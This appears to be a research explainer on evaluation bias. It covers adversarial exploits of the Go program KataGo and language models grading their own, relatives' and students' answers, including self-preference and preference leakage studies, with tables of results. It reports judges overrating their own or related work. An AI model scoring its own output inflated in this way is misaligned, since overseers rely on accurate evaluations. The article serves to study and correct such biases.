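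KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. Its first official release to support them came in July 2026, and the training run began switching its self-play to them in August. By November, a transformer was the highest-rated network in the run. In their announcements, the developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but give no results against adversaries. Tseng's transformer is only a rough guide to how the new networks would perform against adversaries, because it was much weaker and its training included none of KataGo's special ring positions.

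### Average strength and the worst case

One defence of KataGo's ratings is that they measure average strength and were not meant to measure worst-case performance. Much of the evidence supports this. The adversary does not play Go well, and its wins do not show that the ratings rank KataGo's networks in the wrong order or that professionals could beat them by normal play. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had previously exploited the weaknesses the adversary found.

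An average score can also hide a severe weakness even if the rating pool includes an adversary that exploits it. Suppose a network scores 90% against each of 99 equally strong opponents and 4% against an adversary. If it plays all of them equally often, its average score falls only from 90% to 89.1%. Against a single opponent, that drop would equal a loss of about 16 rating points.

Exploitability measures a player's worst case directly. It is the score the best possible opponent could get against that player, minus the score the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Perfect play averages 50% if the two sides take Black and White equally often, so an adversary's score of 95.7% means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 45.7 percentage points.

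The defence is weaker when someone uses the ratings to call KataGo superhuman without saying against whom. An average depends on which opponents are included, and the opponents can change. Once the ring attack was public, a strong human player could use it and expect to win. KataGo's rating had not changed, but it no longer predicted the results of games against that player. On KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the developers similarly warn that one network, apparently tuned to beat superhuman opponents, "might be fragile" in unfamiliar situations.

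Ratings can even rise while results against a particular opponent from outside the system's lineage get worse. Tseng and colleagues tested the original adversary against successive versions of their transformer and of a convolutional network trained in the same way. Both networks became more vulnerable to the adversary as they became stronger at normal Go.

Adding ordinary outside opponents would probably not have revealed the problem. ELF and Leela Zero come from other developers, but they have the same weakness and don't normally build the rings that expose it. Comparing KataGo with them can show whether its ratings exaggerate differences in strength, but finding the ring weakness took an opponent trained to look for weaknesses.

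Tseng and colleagues therefore propose other measures to use alongside a rating. One is the amount of computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. For a 50% win rate, this can never exceed the computing used to train the network itself, because a copy of the network would win half the games. Another is how quickly extra search reduces the adversary's win rate. They also ask whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment, would have avoided the loss, a test that none of the defended networks passes.

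Each of these measures depends on how good the adversary is. Two adversaries trained separately against the nine-round version of KataGo won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Based on those results alone, KataGo would have looked safe with more search. But the adversary from the ninth round beat the same network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

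## Language models grading their own answers

KataGo's rating games could not expose a mistake that both players made. A language model that grades its own answers runs a similar risk, because whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to mark that answer correct. Self-preference, the extra credit a judge gives its own answers, may inflate the scores further. Researchers agree that models often choose their own answers over others, but disagree about how much of this is bias.

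### Early evidence, from 2023 and 2024

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the MT-Bench test for chat assistants and borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for a possible tendency of language models to favour their own answers when acting as judges. The differences it found were small and the data limited, so it could not determine whether the bias existed.

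A year later, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported clearer signs of it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence, because switching the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

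GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two OpenAI models. The models' confidence scores showed self-preference even without human ratings. If two judges agree about quality and one is 70% confident that its own summaries are better, the other should be 30% confident in its own, for a total of 100%. The actual totals were higher, so in at least some cases both models preferred their own summaries.

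To test whether self-recognition causes self-preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. They trained the models on 500 articles and tested them on 500 others. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in proportion. Training on articles from one news collection had the same effect on summaries of articles from the other.

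Panickssery and colleagues then tested two other explanations. One was that fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, but judges' average preference for the new summaries over the old ones was only 46%. The other was that fine-tuning of any kind raised self-preference directly, in which case models trained on unrelated tasks should have broken the pattern. The researchers trained some models to compare summaries by length, vowel count or readability, and others to answer at random or always give the same answer. All of these models fit the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

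The experiment makes a side effect of recognition training a less likely explanation, but something else could still drive both measurements. For example, fine-tuning also made GPT-3.5 more confident when choosing between two options, which could affect both scores. Panickssery and colleagues accept that their experiments support the causal claim but don't fully prove it. They also had no independent check on whether the summaries a model preferred were better.

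### Subtracting real quality

A strong model should often prefer its own answers because they are often better. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct.

| | Own answer correct | Other answer correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Judge picks its own answer | 66 | 14 | 80 |

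The judge gives its own answers 80% of the wins when they deserved 70%, so it overrates them by 10 percentage points. That is the net effect of 14 points of unearned wins and 4 points of earned wins that it missed. Measuring the bias against an even split would put it at 30 points, because that ignores how many wins the answers deserved. An 80% score corresponds to an Elo lead of 241 points and a 70% score to a lead of 147, so grading its own answers inflates the model's rating by 94 Elo points.

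Some of the 14 unearned wins may not depend on who wrote the answer. The judge got those 30 questions wrong, so it may also be bad at grading them. To find out, a researcher can replace the judge's 30 wrong answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge picks 12 of these, only 2 of its 14 unearned wins depend on the answer being its own.

The same judge therefore has a bias of 30, 10 or 2 points, depending on what the researcher subtracts. The 10-point figure measures the error in the rating, and the 2-point figure measures how much of that error comes from the judge favouring its own text. Much of the disagreement between published studies comes from differences in what they subtract.

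### Tests with correct answers and gold panels

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues had eleven open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. The eleven models came from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs, all with checkable answers. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

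Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. They also preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When only one answer was correct and a model in the 70-billion-parameter class chose its own, it was right about 95% to 97% of the time in mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time on the other two tasks.

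When its own answer was the wrong one, the largest Qwen model still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on knowledge questions. Stronger models generally did this more than weaker ones. The model's overall accuracy could still be high because such cases were rare. If it nearly always recognised its own correct answers, its overall accuracy and the 86% failure rate imply only about 4 questions where it alone was wrong for every 100 where it alone was right.

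Essays and advice have no answer key, so Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three models from other families to supply the gold label. They subtracted the panel's win rate for a model from the win rate that the model gave itself. In one comparison, the largest Qwen model gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against a Llama model of similar size, while the panel gave Qwen 54.5% and the Llama model gave it 50.0%. Measured against the panel, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the panel, Qwen would have looked slightly biased, because it rated itself higher than Llama did. With 500 questions, chance could easily produce the 2.2-point gap.

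The panel's verdicts are only an estimate of quality. On 100 questions that people also judged, the panel gave one model 66% of the wins, and people gave that model 63%. These totals were close even though the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual questions, because many of their disagreements cancelled out.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, which seems to contradict the results from checkable tasks. But they measured the error in the overall win rate, while Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. A large model is seldom wrong, so the error in its overall win rate can be small even if it often chooses its own answer in those cases.

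Very small models also show how lack of skill can look like self-preference. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 points against a Llama model 140 times its size. A judge that picked winners at random would give itself half the wins, so if its answers deserved only 8%, it would overrate itself by 42 points without favouring either model.

### Stand-ins for the judge's own answers

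Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by repeating four earlier studies with the substitution from the worked example. When a judge's own answer had lost according to the answer key or gold label, they replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question and measured how much the judge's probability of voting for the losing answer changed.

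| Judge | Task | Average vote for its own losing answers | Excess over stand-ins, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Open-ended instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
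| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model voted for losing answers about half the time, whoever had written them, as a judge choosing at random would. Across 37,448 comparisons, stand-ins accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

Judges varied widely around the average. A judge that favours the stand-ins over its own answers counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that favour themselves. In mathematics the average reduction was 99%, yet the largest Qwen model kept 20 of its 54 points. That result rests on only 20 questions, but large Qwen and Llama models also kept a clear bias on knowledge questions.

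For GPT-4, the control reversed the result Panickssery and colleagues reported. On summaries from one of their two news collections, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own losing summaries than for other models'. The gold label in this test came mainly from GPT-5, a newer model from the same developer, which may itself be biased. A stand-in summary can also be better than the one it replaces, even if both lose to the same opponent. Roytburg and colleagues found that the stand-ins' overall quality closely tracked the judges', but quality is harder to match for summaries than for mathematics answers.

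Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models on a 10-point scale, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They tested only judges that could pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large quality gap, which excluded judges that chose at random. They also subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that left out the judge's own answers. More capable judges did not reliably show less self-preference, and often showed more.

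The definition of equal quality is rough, since the two scorers disagreed by 0.54 points on average about the same answer, more than twice the gap the definition permits. People who grouped the answers by quality agreed with the classification of pairs 79.8% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases.

### Blind judging with opposite results

Two studies from 2026 had newer models grade answers without telling them who wrote each one. One found no self-preference on average, and the other found it in every judge.

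Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 pre-written sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 elements. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

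Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave almost all their scores within a narrow band reduced the average to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

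When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, it varied widely but was not significant on average. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down, even if the average is near zero.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that had written it with the average rank from the other seven. A model could not gain on this measure just by writing good answers, because both ranks applied to the same text.

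On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed the effect.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The difference slightly overstates how far each judge moved its own answer. In a ranking of eight, moving one answer up a place pushes the other seven down by an average of one-seventh of a place. If every judge raised its own answer by the same amount, the measured difference would be 8/7 of the real shift, so a difference of 1.22 places would mean a real shift of about 1.07.

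Random grading explained much of the apparent bias in the earlier studies, but it cannot explain the largest differences here. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers close to that, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them near the top. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so random grading would have lowered their rank. Random grading could explain the small Qwen model's result, because the other judges ranked that model's answers near the bottom.

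The two studies differ in what the judges saw, how they graded and what stood in for quality.

| | Chae and colleagues | Ansari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Choices from a shared list of sentences | Full written answers |
| Grading | One selection at a time, from 1 to 7 | Eight answers ranked together |
| Allowance for quality | A statistical model fitted to all judges' scores | The other seven judges' ranks for the same answer |
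| Average self-preference | 0.003 points, without two judges | 1.22 places |

The material being judged probably matters most. If judges favour familiar wording, formatting or ways of arguing, the two results are compatible, because the story task removed most of these cues and the medical answers kept them. But the medical study has no human verdicts yet because the physicians' review is unfinished. A judge might rank its own answer first because it gives credit for a treatment detail that the other seven judges overlook, and only an expert could tell whether it was right.

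The measured bias also depends on the grading method. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them more than two places higher. A strict judge's raw scores can therefore hide a strong preference for its own answers that is visible in its rankings. Counting only wins can also hide this bias. The small Qwen model placed its own answer above only 18.8% of its competitors but still rated it more highly than the other judges did.

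### When the judge is told whose answer it is

Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of labels. For each judge, they paired one of its own selections with one from another model that the judge had given nearly the same blind scores. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labeled as its own and once labeled as from "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own" than when labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this effect. In six, the "own" label raised scores above the blind level and the other label lowered scores below it. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised the scores of work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

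The true author made almost no difference in this test, but that is not further evidence against blind self-preference. The researchers had chosen pairs that each judge already scored equally, and those scores would have included any blind preference.

Labels also affected how judges graded research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it did not make judges more generous on every criterion.

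In the medical study, however, hiding the models' names did not reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 questions with the model's name shown beside each answer, average self-preference fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

One possible reason for the conflict is that a model name is a weaker cue than "your own", because a judge has to connect the name with itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they took themselves to be, whether or not that was their real identity. Names also have reputations. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, so Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared to mark itself down. Neither study tested both kinds of label on the same material, so this explanation remains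 a guess.

### Why a judge might favour its own text

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own answers because they recognise them, but later evidence for this is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models mostly failed to identify their own text, and that listing the possible authors hardly helped. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which some models did clearly better than chance, and another in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they thought best. The second result suggests another explanation for the link between recognition and preference. If a model claims whichever answer it likes most, its recognition score will follow its preference even if it can't recognise its own text.

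A judge can favour familiar text without identifying its author. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model's own output usually has low perplexity because the model tends to choose words it assigns a high probability. Koki Wataoka and two colleagues found in 2024 that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did. A judge with this preference will favour its own answers, and probably those of related models too.

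Chae and colleagues argue that if familiarity caused self-preference, the effect should have appeared in their blind test, because each model had a characteristic pattern of choices. But all the sentences came from the same list, so no judge had written any of them. The test is therefore evidence against a preference for familiar choices, but provides little evidence about whether models prefer familiar wording.

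Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues measured attention, or how strongly a network draws on particular words, in two versions of a Llama model, one with instruction training and one without. Each version gave its own answers more attention than the other version gave them. This could reflect either recognition or familiarity, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention would change the verdict.

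Shared errors can inflate a self-graded score even if the judge has no preference for its own text. A judge can catch another model's mistakes on questions the judge would have answered correctly, but its own mistakes are all on questions it got wrong, where it is least able to catch them. It will therefore miss more of its own mistakes than of another model's, even though it would grade the same wrong answer the same way whichever model wrote it.

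Roytburg and colleagues' stand-ins remove this effect because they are wrong answers to the same questions. The results were similar, though noisier, when the researchers used only stand-ins with the same wrong answer as the judge. Their 89.6% figure therefore concerns the cause of unearned wins, which still count in any rating based on the judge's verdicts.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

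Leaving out labels is easy and avoids the effect Chae and colleagues measured, but the medical study suggests it is not enough. Other remedies change the text, the instructions or the choice of judge.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had a separate model rewrite both answers in the same style before judging. With an "attractive" style, a small Llama model's self-preference bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and a large one's from 3.3 to 1.4. A humorous style lowered the bias of two Qwen models by less. These partial reductions suggest that style explains some, but not all, of the self-preference. But after rewriting, the judge no longer grades the text that users would see.

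The same researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on one set of conversations. Their biases were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained on different data. This method would be hard to use in practice because people comparing finished models usually cannot retrain them. Shared training may also make the models' preferences more alike without making them more accurate.

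Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first. Using stand-ins as a control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped inconsistently, and the Qwen models' self-preference seemed to rise. Reasoning may help a judge find errors in general without making it treat its own errors differently.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% by asking the judge to compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. But explicit criteria do not always help. In the medical study, the average was 1.26 places without the five grading criteria, almost the same as with them.

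Using judges from several developers is an older remedy. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Adding Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the bias. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a 2024 survey, describes a refinement that gives more weight to judges whose verdicts agree with people's.

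Adding judges to a panel reduces the effect of a model's vote for itself but does not eliminate it. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 across all eight judges, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Excluding each model's vote on its own answers changes these averages to 4.67 and 4.47, and the two models swap fourth and fifth place. This correction requires no new grading when other judges have already graded the same answers.

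Excluding models' votes on their own answers does not correct a bias that the remaining judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model and human ratings of the same samples of behaviour. The model judges' ratings agreed with the tested models' self-reports, but the human ratings did not. Adding more model judges would have made the panel's average more stable without bringing it closer to the human ratings.

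## Judges grading relatives and descendants

Even when a model's votes on its own answers are excluded, its relatives still vote on them. A model can overrate its own work because the text is familiar and because it tends to make the same errors. Its relatives can overrate that work for the same reasons, since shared training data gives related models similar wording and similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the average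 was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing, and the rate was only 2 points higher for models from the same developer.

Kim and colleagues also used one model, the judge, to supply the answer key for marking the others. In an invented example, the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, the model under test gets 70 right, and both miss the same 15, so both are right on 65. If the tested model is unrelated to the judge and repeats its wrong answer on 9 of the 15, the judge marks 74 answers correct. If it is a relative and repeats the wrong answer on 12, the judge marks 77 correct, although the true score is still 70. Kim and colleagues found that judges did overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially relatives, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

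### Judges and their students

Developers often train a small model on answers from a larger one. If the larger model later grades the small one, it may reward habits that the small model copied from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and described three ways the model that writes the training data can be related to the judge. They can be the same model, or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT. One can also inherit from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other's answers.

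The researchers had three judge models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, because a developer's instruction data might already have contained answers from one of the judges. The judges then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

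Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The preference leakage score, PLS, for two teachers is:

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)]

On AlpacaEval, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these results:

| Judge | Wins for GPT-4o's student | Wins for Gemini's student |
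|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge rated its own student higher than the other judge's student. GPT-4o rated its student 9.15 points above that student's two-judge average of 45.95%, a relative increase of 19.9%. Gemini also rated its student 9.15 points above the student's average, which was 54.05%, for a relative increase of 16.9%. The leakage score is the mean of these two increases, 18.4%.

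When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the judges' verdicts, which is 18.3 percentage points here. In Elo terms, GPT-4o rates its own student 36 points ahead of the other, while Gemini rates it 94 points behind. Both judges saw the same answers, so a difference in quality cannot explain the gap, but the calculation doesn't show how much of it comes from each judge.

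| Teachers and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
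| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The last two pairs show little or no leakage, but those judges may still be unfair, because the score only measures how much they disagree. If GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar answers, both could overrate the same student and still score zero. Human verdicts on 100 AlpacaEval questions suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

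Effect sizes also depend on the judging prompt. Rewording it raised the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

Li and colleagues used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to compare the three relationships.

| Data generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% |
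| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% |

In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a second student. On AlpacaEval, the judge favoured the second student at least as strongly as the first. In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the training data, and other GPT and Gemini models judged. Leakage was much lower with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro than with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This may be because the older judges were more distantly related to the models that wrote the data, but they were also less capable, and erratic grading would lower the leakage score too.

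How the student learns from the judge also matters. Fine-tuning on the judge's answers gave an average score of 23.6%, training on its choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and including a few of its answers in the prompt gave −2.7%.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

When Li and colleagues showed judges two answers and asked which came from their own student, the judges were right between 30% and 52% of the time. A small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, against 33% by chance. The answers therefore contain traces of the teacher that asking the judge does not reveal, and hiding the models' names would not remove them.

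Some of the leakage comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, changing the wording made almost no difference.

Leakage also has no clear threshold. When the researchers mixed a judge's answers with human-written text or other models' answers, the score rose steadily with the judge's share of the data. An outsider would need to know that share to estimate leakage, but most developers do not publish their training data. Model names don't reliably show lineage either. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

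Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Three Vicuna models descended from GPT models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a GPT-4 judge, than on LMArena, which uses human votes. The leaderboards also use different questions, so leakage may not be the only cause.

Human labels gave the best correction. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge comparisons and measured how much more often it wrongly favoured the related side than the other. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of human-labelled examples cut that difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Warning GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce the difference, which was 18.3 points.

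### Family preference measured against human scores

The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, which uses human scores to hold quality constant, also measures family bias. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers, and the same nine models scored them on six qualities, including helpfulness and completeness. The full equation for each score is:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (relative's answer) + η + error

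Here δ is the judge's leniency, β is its slope, α is a constant, and η adjusts for the quality being scored. The bonus γ applies only to the judge's own answers, and λ only to answers from other models in its family. A judge that favours only itself would have a positive γ and a λ of zero.

| Judges | Self-bias | Family bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Positive | Positive |
| Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive for 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for the others | Positive |
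| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | Negative for 8B | None found |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | Little or none | None found |

The two older Claude models favoured their relatives without clearly favouring themselves, so testing a judge only on its own answers can miss a family bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness (keeping to the information in the prompt).

The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for answer length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the family. However, the method assumes that people and judges otherwise share the same tastes. If a judge likes a certain style more than people do, and its relatives write in that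 style, the regression counts the difference as family bias.

### Four families judging one another

The four-family test by Awuni and colleagues used a crossed design, in which every judge grades every candidate. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family compared all six pairings of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge graded its own answers. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, each answer got half a point.

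| Candidate family | Score from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The average lift was 0.067, with a 95% interval from 0.053 to 0.084. As with the medical rankings, this slightly overstates how far each judge moved its own family, because raising one family lowers the other three. If all judges behave alike, each one raised its own family by about 0.05.

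A regression showed the same pattern. Sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.31, or by 1.35 after adjusting for quality, length and stylistic similarity. The researchers also had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. On the 248 usable pairs where two raters agreed, adding the human verdict to the regression changed the family coefficient (a log odds ratio) only from 0.370 to 0.382. The two raters disagreed on a third of the 400 pairs, so they may have missed some real differences in quality.

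Familiarity explained more of the family effect. The researchers measured it by the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. On average, judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability in a relative's answer as in an unrelated model's. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family then multiplied the odds by only 1.12, though the effect remained statistically significant.

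This does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Two related models might have learned similar standards for a good answer, which would make the relative's text both more predictable to the judge and more highly rated. To test the cause, researchers would have to vary how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

The half-point rule may also hide some of the preference. Judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemma reversed its choice in 78.8%. A judge that picked at random would reverse half the time, so Gemma was mostly choosing by position. Among pairs where the choice stayed the same, the average lift was 0.211, but this is not a corrected estimate for the whole panel because judges less influenced by position contribute more of those pairs.

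In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates disagreed with the balanced panel on 18.5% of individual comparisons. The overall order was more stable. Averaging all four judges puts Qwen first, followed by Llama, Gemma and Yi, and leaving out each family's own judge gives the same order. If each family had only its own judge's score, Gemma would tie with Llama. The experiment did not re-rank a public leaderboard.

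### Null results and reversals

Family preference varies greatly by task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges check answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its relatives' failures by the same rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference.

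| Judge | Following instructions | Code | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.50 | 8.95 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.02 |

Programs supplied the correct verdicts for the first two tasks. For medical chat, the reference verdict was the majority vote of five models, one from each family.

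GPT-5's ratio for code is large partly because it made few errors, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio of 12 could mean that a judge wrongly passed 12% of one group's failures and 1% of the other's. The ratio also compares different models' answers, so it will rise if a relative's mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation for GPT-5's preference for its own code by dividing the answers into four groups of similar difficulty. The ratio was 20 overall, but between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and zero in the easiest.

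Differences in quality can also make a model that favors its own answers appear to mark them down. On medical chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 0.90 for its own answers, but this rose to 1.13 when the comparison included only models of similar quality. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio stayed at 0.71, so quality doesn't seem to explain why it marks itself down.

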